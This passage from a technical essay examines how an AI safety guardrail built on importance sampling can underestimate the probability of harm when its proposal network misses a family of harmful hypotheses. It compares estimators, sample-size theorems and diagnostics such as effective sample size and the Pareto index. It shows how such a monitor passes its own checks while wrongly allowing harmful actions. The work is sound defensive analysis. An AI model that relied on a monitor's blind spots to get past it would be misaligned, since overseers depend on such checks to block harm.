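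Even with these methods, the guardrail would probably miss the overlooked family. Suppose it has a perfect posterior sampler and uses 500 draws for the denominator. It uses the other 500 for the numerator, drawing only harmful hypotheses but favouring the familiar family as heavily as before. Each numerator draw now has a probability of 0.0002 of coming from the overlooked family, so the expected number of draws from it is 0.1, the same as with the original 1,000 draws. The estimate's standard deviation is 0.032, no better than before. If a single denominator draw had a relative standard deviation of 1, a single numerator draw would have one of 64, and the best split would give the numerator 985 of the 1,000 draws. That would raise the chance of drawing the overlooked family at least once from 10 percent to only 18 percent.

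Using separate samples can even make the estimate worse. If every hypothesis gave the action a 1 percent chance of harm, the self-normalised estimate would be 0.01 from any sample, because the same weights appear in the numerator and denominator and cancel. With two independent samples, the weights no longer cancel, so the estimate can differ from 0.01. Rainforth and colleagues therefore expect the largest gains when the harm-weighted posterior looks very different from the posterior, as it does when harm is rare.

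### Linking the two samples

Branchini and Elvira (2024), in *Generalizing Self-Normalized Importance Sampling with Couplings*, recover some of that cancellation while keeping two proposals. They draw hypotheses in pairs, one for the numerator and one for the denominator, and make the members of each pair depend on each other. For a positive quantity such as harm, the large-sample variance of the result, divided by *p*², is

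(numerator variance + denominator variance − 2 × covariance) ÷ *n*,

where the variances and covariance are those of a single pair, after dividing each part by its true value. The proposals fix the variances, and the pairing determines the covariance. A good pairing makes the two parts too high together and too low together, so that the errors partly cancel in the ratio. Self-normalising is the special case in which both members of the pair are the same hypothesis. TABI with equal sample sizes is the case in which they are independent.

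Pairing can matter a great deal when the weights vary widely. Branchini and Elvira show that a suitable pairing can give the ratio finite variance even when the numerator and denominator each have infinite variance. With independent draws from the same two proposals, the ratio's variance would be infinite.

To produce a pair, their method draws two linked sets of random numbers between 0 and 1 and transforms each set into a draw from its own proposal. A program can learn the link between the sets. Their comparisons leave out the computation needed to learn it, so they show what a good pairing can achieve once someone has found it. The method applies to hypotheses described by real numbers. A network that writes theories symbol by symbol would need another way to link its draws, perhaps by using the same random numbers at corresponding steps.

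How much pairing helps when harm is rare depends on the error in the denominator. If the posterior sampler is accurate, the denominator's weights are nearly constant, so there is little error to cancel. Pairing is more useful when that sampler is poor, provided the errors in the numerator and denominator can be made positively correlated.

### Solving for the harm probability

Owen's 2025 method avoids having to sample the whole posterior for the denominator. It uses the fact that the harm probability is the value *m* at which

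sum of prior × likelihood × (*h* − *m*) = 0.

Hypotheses that predict more harm than *m* contribute positive terms, and those that predict less contribute negative ones. For the lawn at *m* = 0.041, the burst pipe contributes 0.01 × 0.559 = 0.00559. Rain and the sprinkler contribute −0.03 × 0.021 and −0.16 × 0.031, which add up to −0.00559. Owen estimates the positive and negative parts from separate proposals, then finds the *m* that makes them sum to zero. The unknown total multiplies both parts equally, so it doesn't affect the answer.

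If each hypothesis predicts certain harm or none, the solution is simple. Let *H* be the estimated sum of prior × likelihood over harmful hypotheses and *O* the estimated sum over harmless ones. Balancing (1 − *m*) × *H* against *m* × *O* gives

*m* = *H* / (*H* + *O*).

With ideal proposals for both parts, the large-sample variance can be made arbitrarily close to zero. The guardrail must compute normalised probabilities under both proposals or have the ratio of their normalising constants. Since *m* is unknown beforehand, each proposal must also cover the hypotheses that would fall on its side for any value of *m* near the truth. Owen proves that the estimate converges and derives its large-sample error, but does not specify how to train the proposals.

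The method is most attractive when the two parts are easier to sample than the whole posterior. When harm is rare, splitting the posterior gives little of this advantage, because the harmless hypotheses make up nearly all of it (98.9 percent in the running example). *H* also depends on the same harmful draws as TABI's numerator, so a proposal that almost never produces the overlooked family will usually make *H* about eleven times too small.

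## When the corrected estimate comes out too low

The corrected estimate is too low in most runs when the proposal seldom draws from a group of hypotheses that accounts for much of the probability of harm. In the running example, 90.5 percent of 1,000-draw runs include no hypotheses from the overlooked family, and in those runs the guardrail allows an action it should block.

| Draws from the overlooked family | Share of runs | Ordinary estimate | Self-normalised estimate |
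|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| One | 9.0% | 0.101 | 0.093 |
| Two or more | 0.5% | 0.201 or more | 0.169 or more |

### The average run and the typical run

The ordinary estimate is still unbiased, so its average over all possible runs is 0.011. But the guardrail makes only one run, and in any single run the estimate is either eleven times too low or at least eight times too high.

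Skewness measures this lopsidedness as the average cubed difference from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. A symmetric distribution has a skewness of 0, and the waiting time for a random event, which has a long right tail, has a skewness of 2. In the example, a single draw's weight times harm has a skewness of about 100. Averaging *n* draws divides this by √*n*, which leaves 3.2 at 1,000 draws and 1 at 10,000. Importance sampling tends to produce this shape because weights cannot be negative and must average one, so many small weights have to balance a few very large ones. *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (2018) studies the same problem in machine learning, where weights correct for a difference between two sources of data. The estimate is unbiased there too, but its variance can be infinite if the weights are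 large.

Skewness can also bias the combined estimate from several runs, even when each run's estimate is unbiased. Programs often pool estimates by giving more weight to those with a smaller estimated variance. *The square root rule for adaptive importance sampling* (2019) warns against this because it pulls the result down when the estimates are positively skewed. Suppose that, in the running example, the guardrail makes ten runs and only one includes the overlooked family. That run's estimated variance is about 0.01, and each other run's is about 0.000000001. Pooling by variance gives the run with the overlooked family a ten-millionth of the weight of each other run, so the pooled estimate is again 0.001. A plain average of the ten runs would give 0.011.

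### The same failure in simpler problems

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling* proves that an unbiased estimate can come out too low in almost every run. In its example, a number follows the standard normal distribution, and harm occurs if the number is above γ or below −*k*γ. The proposal is a normal distribution of the same width centred on γ, so it almost never reaches the lower tail. If γ = 3 and *k* = 0.8, the upper tail has probability 0.00135 and the lower tail 0.0082, so the true probability of harm is 0.0095. But the proposal draws from the lower tail only once in 30 million times. A run of 1,000 draws will therefore almost certainly give about 0.00135, a seventh of the true value, with an apparent error of around 6 percent. The paper's theorem shows that this gets worse as γ grows. The true variance grows exponentially, while the variance seen in a typical run stays modest.

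Balsubramani (2026), in *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events*, gives an example with four equally important regions. Someone draws letters at random from a four-letter alphabet, and the event is that one letter makes up at least half the sample. If the sampler favours one letter, it finds the cases in which that letter dominates and misses those in which another letter does. The estimate settles at a quarter of the true probability, with a small reported error.

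Samplers that adapt as they run can also miss a region. In an engineering test with three failure regions, *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) found that a competing method missed the third while adapting, which biased its estimate of the failure probability. Multilevel splitting, which reaches rare events in stages, can fail in a similar way.

Missing a region does not always matter. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* points out that a region can dominate an estimator's variance while contributing almost nothing to the probability. If the overlooked family had a posterior mass of 0.0001 instead of 0.010, the true harm probability would be 0.0011, and a run that missed the family would give an estimate only 9 percent too low. The paper proves that, for a broad class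 of problems and a moderate number of draws, it is enough to aim at the most likely way for the event to happen, because the less likely ways become negligible as the event gets rarer. This result does not assure the same for a guardrail, because the harmful family its network finds most easily may not be the most probable one.

### How many draws are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, worked out roughly how many draws a given proposal needs. For a rare event, the answer depends on how well the proposal matches the harmful posterior. For each harmful hypothesis, let

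*r* = probability under the harmful posterior ÷ probability under the proposal.

The ratio *r* is the importance weight divided by *p*, the true harm probability. If every hypothesis predicts either certain harm or none, the ordinary estimate divided by *p* is the plain average of *r* over the draws, counting harmless draws as zero. The harmful posterior assigns probability 1/11 to the familiar family and 10/11 to the overlooked family, so *r* is 0.18 for the familiar family and 9,091 for the overlooked one.

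The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the proposal from the harmful posterior is the average of the natural logarithm of *r*, taken over the harmful posterior:

*L* = sum over harmful hypotheses of (harmful posterior × log *r*).

It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the proposal neglects hypotheses to which the harmful posterior gives a lot of probability. Theorem 1.3 of the paper gives the number of draws needed as about exp(*L*). In full, for any *t* ≥ 0 and any δ between 0 and 1:

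- With *n* = exp(*L* + *t*) draws, the average of |estimate/*p* − 1| is at most exp(−*t*/4) + 2√P(log *r* > *L* + *t*/2).
- With *n* = exp(*L* − *t*) draws, the probability that the estimate is at least (1 − δ)*p* is at most exp(−*t*/2) + P(log *r* ≤ *L* − *t*/2)/(1 − δ).

The probabilities on the right are for a hypothesis drawn from the harmful posterior. If log *r* is nearly always close to *L*, these probabilities become small once *t* is moderately large. The estimate is then accurate when the number of draws is well above exp(*L*), and with high probability too low when the number is well below exp(*L*).

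With too few draws, the error is downward because the sample probably contains no hypothesis with a large *r*, meaning one above exp(*L* − *t*/2). Since *r* averages one over the proposal, a single draw has a large *r* with probability at most exp(−(*L* − *t*/2)). The chance of getting at least one in exp(*L* − *t*) draws is therefore at most exp(−*t*/2). Without one, the estimate includes only hypotheses with smaller *r*, and these hold little of the harmful posterior.

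Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, explains the lower limit in another way. The weights on *n* draws are most uneven when a single draw has all the weight, and their divergence from equal weights is then log *n*. If the harmful posterior diverges from the proposal by more than log *n*, *n* weighted draws cannot represent the difference. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) derives the same required number of draws from the theory of very unlikely events.

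For the running example,

*L* = (1/11) × (−1.70) + (10/11) × 9.12 = 8.13,

and exp(8.13) is about 3,400. The guardrail's 1,000 draws fall short of this. But 3,400 would not be enough either, as the table shows.

| Draws | Runs with nothing from the overlooked family | Runs in which the guardrail allows the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 3,400 | 71% | 71% |
| 9,100 | 40% | 40% |
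| 30,000 | 5% | 20% |

It takes about 30,000 draws to have a 95 percent chance of including the overlooked family. Even then, one run in five gives the wrong decision, because the guardrail needs at least two draws from that family to decide correctly. With 30,000 draws, a single one from the overlooked family adds only 100/30,000 = 0.0033 to the estimate. Adding the 0.001 from the familiar family gives 0.0043, which is still under the threshold.

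The gap between 3,400 and 30,000 comes from the spread of the log-weights. In the example, log *r* is either −1.70 or 9.12, and its standard deviation over the harmful posterior is 3.1. That corresponds to a factor of about 22 in the number of draws in either direction, so the theorem places the required number only between about 150 and 76,000. At 1,000 draws, it guarantees that at least 28 percent of runs give less than half the true value, but the actual figure is 90.5 percent. Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to make their bounds tight. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) makes the general point that the variance of the log-weight determines how sharp the threshold is. It also notes that the theorem's error bound shrinks only as the fourth root of the number of draws, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many draws.

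The threshold is more informative when many small mismatches add up. In one of their examples, the proposal is 100 tosses of a fair coin and the target is 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. This resembles a network that builds a hypothesis in 100 steps and is slightly wrong at each. In this example, exp(*L*) is about 3,700. In about two thirds of runs of 1,000 draws from the proposal, no sequence has 67 or more heads, although such sequences hold nearly four fifths of the target's probability. The estimated total in those runs averages only 22 percent of the correct value, even though no single family is missing.

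A proposal can do well on ordinary questions and still fail on harm. For a quantity that is not small, Chatterjee and Diaconis use the divergence of the proposal from the whole posterior. In the running example that is 0.71, and exp(0.71) is about 2. A few dozen draws would give a fair answer to a question that divides the ordinary hypotheses evenly. The harm probability requires thousands of times as many, because an absolute error of 0.01 is unimportant for a probability of one half and ruinous for a probability of 0.011. (Branchini and Elvira prove related bounds for self-normalised and paired estimates that take the quantity of interest into account.)

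### The exact condition

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replace the approximate threshold with an exact condition. They consider a series of problems that may become steadily harder, for instance because the event becomes rarer, while the number of draws changes too. The estimate divided by *p* converges to one if and only if

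*r* ÷ *n* → 0, for a hypothesis drawn from the harmful posterior.

The convergence is in probability, so a few hypotheses may have a large *r* as long as their share of the harmful posterior goes to zero. For any fixed problem, *r*/*n* eventually goes to zero, so a guardrail can use the condition only as a guide: *r*/*n* should be small for nearly all of the harmful posterior.

In the running example, *r*/*n* for the overlooked family is 9.1 at 1,000 draws, 0.3 at 30,000 and 0.009 at a million. This ratio equals the family's share of the harm divided by the expected number of draws from it. So the guardrail's expected number of draws should be large for every family that holds a substantial share of the harm.

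Beh and colleagues also explain why exp(*L*) can be misleading. When *n* is far above exp(*L*), the average of log(*r*/*n*) is very negative, but *r*/*n* can still be large for an important part of the harmful posterior. Suppose the two harmful families each held half of the harm, with the same proposal as before. Then *r* would be about 1 for the familiar family and 5,000 for the overlooked one. The familiar family brings down the average of the logarithms, so exp(*L*) is only 71, but a 95 percent chance of drawing the overlooked family would still take 30,000 draws.

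Drawing many harmful hypotheses doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate either. Beh and colleagues show that the expected number of draws from the event must grow without limit for the estimate to converge, but that this alone does not guarantee convergence. The running example's proposal produces many harmful draws, but nearly all of them come from the smaller family.

The skew produced 45 times as many harmful draws as plain sampling would have, but it made the estimate far less reliable. If the guardrail could draw from the exact posterior, every harmful hypothesis would have *r* = 1/*p* = 91, with no spread. A thousand draws would give 0.011 ± 0.003, and the guardrail would wrongly allow the action in about 4 percent of runs instead of 90.5 percent.

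The lopsided proposal compares better with plain sampling when harm is rarer. If both harmful masses were ten thousand times smaller and the proposal stayed the same, *r* for the overlooked family would still be 9,091, because it depends only on the family's share of the harm. For plain sampling, *r* would rise to about 909,000. By this measure, the lopsided proposal is better when the harm probability is below 1/9,091, or about 0.00011, though it would still need tens of thousands of draws.

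### Weights with infinite variance

The overlooked family's weight is large but finite, so the variance is finite. If the weights have no upper limit, the variance can be infinite. One example is an endless series of harmful families, each with half the posterior mass of the one before, and a proposal that gives each an eighth of the probability of the one before. Something like this could happen if a network too rarely built long hypotheses. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume every draw is harmful and ignore the rest of the posterior.

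| Family | Share of the harmful posterior | Probability under the proposal | *r* | Contribution to the average of *r*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 7/8 | 4/7 | 2/7 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 7/64 | 16/7 | 4/7 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 7/512 | 64/7 | 8/7 |
| *k* | 1/2^*k* | 7/8^*k* | 4^*k*/7 | 2^*k*/7 |

The average of *r* over the proposal is one, as it must be. But the contributions in the last column double from each family to the next, so the average of *r*² and the variance are both infinite. The probability that *r* exceeds a large value *w* falls roughly in proportion to *w* to the power −1.5. Weights with this kind of power-law tail are called heavy-tailed. For a smooth power law with an exponent between 1 and 2, the mean is finite and the variance is infinite. *Point Process-based Monte Carlo estimation* (2014) notes that sums of such quantities follow a stable law, one of a family of heavy-tailed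 distributions, instead of the usual bell curve.

With 1,000 draws, 78 percent of runs contain nothing beyond the fourth family. These runs miss the last sixteenth of the harm, so their estimates average about 94 percent of the true value. A single draw from the seventh family, which occurs about once in 300 runs, adds 2.3 times the true value to the estimate. Eight times as many draws typically reach one family further and halve the missing share. If the variance were finite, four times as many draws would eventually be enough to halve the error.

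Most of these runs are therefore quite accurate despite the infinite variance, a possibility Sanz-Alonso also points out. In the running example, the variance is finite but the answer is nearly always wrong by a factor of eleven. Variance is a poor guide in both cases because it depends on the average of *r* over the harmful posterior, which a few enormous values can dominate. *The Wasserstein Cost of Importance Sampling* (Coste and Goldman, 2026) gives the equivalent formula for a whole target distribution, in which the variance of the weights is the average weight of a draw from the target, minus one. Chatterjee and Diaconis average log *r* instead of *r*, which reduces the influence of extreme values. For the coin tosses, their criterion requires about 3,700 draws and the variance criterion about 2.8 million.

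Infinite variance can also come from a proposal that looks well chosen. Beh and colleagues study a bell-curve posterior with harm beyond a distant cutoff. The natural proposal is another bell curve, with the mean and variance of the harmful region. As the cutoff moves outward, exp(*L*) approaches about 1.5, so any steadily growing number of draws is enough for the estimate to converge, while plain sampling needs far more than 1/*p*. But the harmful region is narrow in the direction of the cutoff, and so is the fitted proposal. Its tail is thinner than the posterior's, and the weights grow without limit further out. The variance of the estimate is infinite whenever the proposal's variance in that direction is below one half, and with the cutoff at three standard deviations it is 0.07.

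For plain sampling, by contrast, *r* is always 1/*p*. Beh and colleagues therefore conjecture that, with enough draws for both methods to work, plain sampling may converge faster than even this proposal. They have not proved this, and it is little help when a catastrophe is so unlikely that plain sampling would never find it.

### When the estimate is too high instead

The direction of the error depends on what the proposal misses. Suppose a typical run misses a group of hypotheses with posterior mass *m* and average predicted harm *g*, and samples the rest well. The ordinary estimate is then about *p* − *m* × *g*. The self-normalised estimate also loses the group from its denominator, so it is about

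(*p* − *m* × *g*) ÷ (1 − *m*).

This is below *p* if *g* is greater than *p*, and above *p* if *g* is less.

Suppose the proposal covers both harmful families well but almost never draws a group of ordinary hypotheses that holds 0.9 of the posterior. The typical self-normalised estimate is then 0.011/0.1 = 0.11, ten times too high. The ordinary estimate stays at 0.011, because harmless hypotheses contribute nothing to it. A proposal trained mainly to find harm could well have this fault, since it may learn only a few kinds of harmless explanation. If the proposal also missed the overlooked harmful family, the self-normalised estimate would be 0.001/0.09 = 0.011, which is close to correct only because two serious errors cancel almost exactly.

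Hypotheses the proposal missed cannot make the ordinary estimate too high. The estimate is too high when a run happens to include a hypothesis with a very large weight, as in the one run in ten that finds the overlooked family. In those runs the guardrail correctly blocks the action, but its estimate is about nine times too high. If the threshold were 0.05, the action's true harm probability of 0.011 would be acceptable, but the guardrail would still block the action in those runs.

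## Checking whether the weights can be trusted

Most checks use only the weights of the draws from a single run and the harm that each drawn hypothesis predicts. In the running example, a typical run of 1,000 draws contains about 500 ordinary hypotheses with a weight of 1.978 each, about 500 familiar harmful ones with a weight of 0.002 each, and none from the overlooked family, whose hypotheses have a weight of 100 each. A useful check would flag such a run.

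### The largest weight's share

The quickest check is to divide the largest weight by the sum of the weights. This ratio is 1/*n* if all *n* weights are equal, and close to 1 if a single draw dominates the estimate. It detects weight degeneracy, in which a few draws carry nearly all the weight. Chatterjee and Diaconis give 0.01 as an example of a cut-off, though they apply it to the ratio's average over many runs. The reciprocal of the ratio is also a rough count of useful draws, and *A Survey of Monte Carlo Methods for Parameter Estimation* (2021) lists it as one version of the effective sample size.

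In the typical run of the example, the largest share is 1.978/990 = 0.002, well below the cut-off, because the sample does not include the weight of 100 that should raise an alarm.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size (ESS) is the number of draws from the posterior itself that would give an estimate as accurate as the *n* weighted draws:

ESS = *n* × (variance of the plain average of *n* posterior draws) ÷ (variance of the self-normalised estimate).

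Nobody can compute these variances without already knowing a good deal about the answer, so programs use an approximation that Augustine Kong proposed in a 1992 technical report. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, fill in the steps that Kong left out. In condensed form, with weights scaled to average one, the argument starts from the large-sample variance of the self-normalised estimate:

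variance ≈ (1/*n*) × posterior average of *w*(*h* − *p*)².

Kong's approximation replaces the average of this product by the product of the averages:

posterior average of *w*(*h* − *p*)² ≈ (posterior average of *w*) × (posterior average of (*h* − *p*)²).

The last factor also appears in the variance of the plain average, so it cancels, and predicted harm drops out of the formula. What remains is *n* divided by the posterior average of *w*, which equals the proposal average of *w*². Estimating that from the sample gives the usual formula:

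ESS ≈ (sum of *w*)² ÷ (sum of *w*²).

There is no agreed cut-off for the effective sample size (ESS). People who use samplers that work in stages often treat an ESS below half the number of draws as a sign of trouble, while the gravitational-wave astronomers accepted a median ESS of a few percent of the draws.

In the typical run of the example, the formula gives 990²/1,956 = 501, just over half the draws, but the true value for the question of harm is about 11. The formula is too high partly because it assumes that large weights do not go together with large values of (*h* − *p*)², and the overlooked family has both. The exact average of *w*²(*h* − *p*)² is 0.978, while Kong's product is 0.032, so the formula would give 338 even with the true average of *w*². The typical run also underestimates the average of *w*² because it contains no weight of 100, which raises the result from 338 to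 501.

Elvira and colleagues conclude that the formula relies on so many assumptions that it is hard to regard it as even a reasonable approximation. Its value always lies between 1 and *n*, so it cannot reveal an infinite variance, for which the true ESS is zero, or show that a proposal is better than plain sampling. If the example's proposal drew the two harmful families in proportion to their posterior masses, with half the draws still harmful, its 1,000 draws would be worth about 23,000 draws from the posterior, but the formula would give 511. It gives almost the same value for a proposal whose 1,000 draws are worth 11.

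The formula also ignores which hypotheses the weights belong to. If a program copies one hypothesis 1,000 times and gives every copy the same weight, the ESS is 1,000. Elvira and colleagues show that this can be badly misleading for rare events. In their example, the proposal is identical to the target, so every weight is 1 and the ESS equals the number of draws, but the relative error of the estimated probability grows without limit as the event becomes rarer. A guardrail that sampled the posterior directly would likewise have a perfect ESS in every run, including runs that found no harm.

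### Including predicted harm in the check

Elvira and colleagues suggest applying the formula to weight times predicted harm:

harm-specific ESS = (sum of *w* × *h*)² ÷ (sum of (*w* × *h*)²).

The harm-specific ESS reaches its maximum, *n*, when the proposal is the harmful posterior, which is the ideal proposal for the ordinary estimate. In the example's typical run, it is 500 because the 500 harmful draws all have the same weight. It is far more sensitive than the usual ESS to a draw from the overlooked family. A single such draw supplies 99 percent of the estimated harm and lowers the harm-specific ESS to 1.02.

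A guardrail that self-normalises can't rely on the effective sample size (ESS) alone. If every draw comes from the harmful posterior, both versions of ESS equal *n*, but the estimate is 1 whatever the true probability of harm is. The guardrail also has to check that it has drawn enough harmless hypotheses.

Other versions measure the unevenness of the weights differently. The usual ESS depends on the squared distance between the normalised weights and a set of equal weights, and Martino, Elvira and Louzada (2016), in *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures*, derive alternatives from other measures of distance. One of these uses entropy. If *v* is a draw's weight divided by the sum of the weights, then

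entropy-based ESS = exp(−sum of *v* × log *v*).

Sanz-Alonso recommends the entropy-based ESS for weights with infinite variance, where the usual ESS can be needlessly low because squaring exaggerates the largest weights. (His paper prints an extra factor of 1/*n* inside the exponential, which would give at least 993 for any set of 1,000 weights.) The entropy-based ESS is less sensitive to large weights, which is a drawback for a guardrail. In the example, it only falls from 504 to 387 when the run includes the overlooked family.

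### The Pareto tail index

The checks so far summarise the sampled weights. The Pareto tail index is estimated from the largest of them and indicates how much larger the unseen weights might be. In *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024) fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for upper tails, to the *M* largest of *n* weights, where *M* is the smaller of 0.2*n* and 3√*n*. With 1,000 draws, *M* is 94. The fitted shape parameter, k̂ ("k-hat"), measures how heavy the tail is. If the true shape *k* is positive, averages of powers of the weights are finite only for powers below 1/*k*, so the variance is infinite when *k* exceeds one half. A negative *k* means the weights have an upper limit.

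Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, set the limit for a usable estimate at 0.7, whatever the number of draws. The current limit is stricter for small samples:

k̂ < min(1 − 1/log₁₀ *n*, 0.7).

The limit on k̂ is 0.5 for 100 draws, 0.67 for 1,000, and 0.7 from about 2,200 upwards. By the same rule, a sample needs at least 10^(1/(1 − k̂)) draws, which is 100 at k̂ = 0.5 and 100,000 at k̂ = 0.8. The factor of ten is a rule of thumb that Vehtari and colleagues chose partly from experiments, and they derive the limits for estimates whose largest weights have also been smoothed using the fitted tail. The *pareto diags* function, in software from the widely used statistics project Stan, reports k̂, its limit and the minimum number of draws. The same limit appears in *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026).

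The index has a good record on the problems it was designed for. Vehtari and colleagues tested it on statistical models of 105 proteins, where they could compute the right answers by brute force. The reported errors were accurate when k̂ was below 0.7 and too small when it was above. In another test, they used a proposal whose weights have an upper limit, so their variance is always finite. As they raised the number of dimensions to 1,024, the limit rose to about 2 × 10⁷⁷, and none of the 10,000 draws had a weight close to it. The index rose above 0.7, flagging a problem that a check for finite variance would have missed.

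Some answers can still be right when k̂ is high. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) compared fast approximations with a slower standard method and found no clear relation between k̂ and prediction error, although higher values went with prediction intervals that were too wide. For a guardrail, it makes sense to compute k̂ for the weights multiplied by predicted harm as well as for the weights alone. Vehtari and colleagues describe such a version and use the larger of the two k̂ values to judge a self-normalised estimate.

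Unseen weights can be judged from seen ones if the large weights form a continuous range and the sample has reached part of it. But if the sample misses a whole family of hypotheses, the weights in that family can be unrelated to any in the sample. Yao and colleagues call k̂ a local check for this reason. If the posterior has two separate peaks and the proposal covers only one, the weights in the covered peak are nearly constant and k̂ gives no warning. Vehtari and colleagues concede that a heavy tail can look thin, but they call such examples artificial and report that, except in very small samples, they have not met one in practice. Their experience is less reassuring for a guardrail, because its network may have learned to sample one kind of harm and miss another.

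### The checks on the running example

The table compares a typical run with one that includes a single draw from the overlooked family. The weights within each group are assumed to be spread evenly over a range 5 percent wide, to give the Pareto fit a tail to use. The standard error is the one a program would calculate from the draws themselves for the ordinary estimate.

| | Cut-off | Family missed | Family found once |
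|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary estimate (true value 0.011) | | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| Reported standard error (true value 0.032) | | 0.00003 | 0.10 |
| Largest weight's share | below 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.092 |
| Largest share of weight × harm | below 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.99 |
| ESS | often 500 | 501 | 99 |
| Harm-specific ESS | none agreed | 500 | 1.02 |
| Entropy-based ESS | none agreed | 504 | 387 |
| k̂ | below 0.67 | well below 0 | about 0.5 |
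| k̂ for weight × harm | below 0.67 | well below 0 | about 0.8 |

The run that misses the family passes every check that has a cut-off. Its reported standard error is a thousand times too small, which makes the estimate appear to be more than a hundred standard errors below the guardrail's threshold of 0.005. The run that finds the family fails most of the checks, although the guardrail correctly blocks the action in that run. In the same run, k̂ for the weights alone still stays under its limit, because one extreme value among 94 changes the fit only modestly.

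Discarding runs with a low ESS would make the problem worse, because the program would throw away the runs that had found the overlooked family and redraw until the estimate was 0.001. A failed check should count as evidence about the proposal, and the draws that caused it should stay in the estimate.

### Why the reported error cannot certify the estimate

The standard error in the table comes from the empirical variance, which is the variance formula with sample averages in place of true ones. People often keep drawing until the empirical variance falls below a chosen tolerance. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this rule is unsound for the ordinary estimate. For any tolerance ε, there is a number of draws, at most ε⁻² × 2^(1 + ε⁻³), at which the empirical variance is below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. This number is the same for every target, every proposal and every quantity whose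 average square under the target is at most one. But the number of draws needed for an accurate estimate can be arbitrarily large, so for a hard enough problem the rule will almost certainly stop too early.

The bound has no practical use, since it is about 2 × 10³⁰³ for ε = 0.1, but the failure appears much sooner in examples. In the coin-tossing example, the estimated standard deviation stays fairly small over a million draws, even early on, when the estimate is badly wrong. A small empirical variance is necessary for an accurate estimate but does not guarantee one. Chatterjee and Diaconis suspect, without proof, that the self-normalised versions have the same fault. They also expect problems with any check that is itself an importance-sampling estimate, including an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that determines how many draws are needed.

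They propose instead using the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated runs of the same size. This average always lies between 0 and 1, so a program can estimate it reliably by repeating the runs, and it does not require a normalised posterior. In the coin example, it correctly shows that small samples are inadequate. They also tried it on Donald Knuth's problem of using a random sample of paths to estimate how many paths cross a 10-by-10 grid without crossing themselves. Averaged over 31 runs, the share was above 0.2 with 1,000 sampled paths and tiny with 100,000. They prove that the average share must be small when the estimate is accurate, but it can also be small when the estimate is inaccurate.

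Their own counterexample involves a missed family. The proposal picks each of *N* points with equal probability, while the target gives one point just over half of its probability. Until the number of draws is comparable to *N*, most runs miss that point and every weight in those runs is one half, so the average share is small.

In the running example, the exact average share is 0.0105, barely above the cut-off. Using weight times harm raises it to 0.094, a clear warning. But repeating the 1,000-draw run 31 times helps mainly by adding draws, since 31,000 draws would have a 95 percent chance of finding the overlooked family anyway.

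If the posterior is normalised, a program can also check whether the weights average one. In a typical run of the example they average about 0.99, and the missing 0.01 is the mass of the overlooked family. But random variation in the number of ordinary draws gives this average a standard error of 0.03, so the program would need about 39,000 draws to detect a shortfall of 0.01.

### Scoring hypotheses from another source

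To detect a missed family reliably, the program needs a member of it from somewhere other than the proposal. Given such a hypothesis, it can compute or estimate the weight in the usual way, using the probability that the network would have generated it. It can then calculate how much a single draw of this hypothesis would have added to the ordinary estimate:

jump = *w* × *h* ÷ *n*.

For a member of the overlooked family, the jump is 100/1,000 = 0.1, which is 100 times the typical estimate and 20 times the threshold, so the estimate cannot be trusted. For a hypothesis that predicts certain harm, the jump divided by the true harm probability equals the ratio *r*/*n* in the condition that Beh and colleagues prove.

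Ten elevenths of the harmful posterior lies in the overlooked family. If the outside hypotheses really are draws from that posterior, one draw exposes the fault with probability 0.91, and two draws expose it with probability 0.99. If 59 independent draws from the harmful posterior all have small jumps, then with 95 percent confidence the hypotheses with large jumps hold less than 5 percent of the harm.

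Getting such draws is the hard part. One way is to run a Markov chain, a program that repeatedly proposes a small change to a hypothesis and accepts or rejects it. The acceptance rule makes the chain visit hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probability in the long run. If the chain also rejects every change that leads to a harmless hypothesis, it samples the harmful posterior without needing the unknown total. But it can stay in one family for its whole run if no series of small, plausible changes leads to another. Starting it from the network's own harmful draws would usually place it in the familiar family, so chains should start from widely different hypotheses. Successive states also resemble one another, so 59 of them give less information than 59 independent draws.

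A second network, trained separately, can jump between families of hypotheses that a chain cannot connect. But it is a less independent check if it shares the first network's design, training examples and reward for harm. In that case both networks may well miss the same family, and their agreement would then be little evidence that the weights can be trusted.

People can also write hypotheses, if they specify each one fully enough for a computer to calculate its prior and likelihood. These hypotheses are not draws from a known distribution, so even a hundred with small jumps would not limit how large the missed share could be. A large jump doesn't necessarily mean that much of the harm probability was missed, either. A hypothesis with a posterior probability of 10⁻¹² and a proposal probability of 10⁻¹⁸ has a weight of a million, but contributes almost nothing to the harm probability unless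 there are very many similar hypotheses. A Markov chain started from that hypothesis can search for them.

One can also add up the posterior masses of distinct harmful hypotheses directly. If someone wrote down a single hypothesis holding half the mass of the overlooked family, it would contribute 0.005. Adding the 0.001 from the familiar family would bring the harm probability to at least 0.006, which is above the threshold. Converting prior times likelihood into posterior mass requires dividing by an unknown total, but a typical run of the example estimates that total to within a few percent.

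### Planting hypotheses of known mass

Another approach is to test the sampler on cases where the answer is known. Yao and colleagues describe such a check for approximate posteriors, based on earlier work on validating statistical software. The check draws a true value from the prior, simulates data from it, computes the approximate posterior for those data, and records the fraction of that posterior that lies below the true value. If the posterior were exact, these fractions would be spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many repetitions. If they are skewed toward 0 or 1, the approximation is biased.

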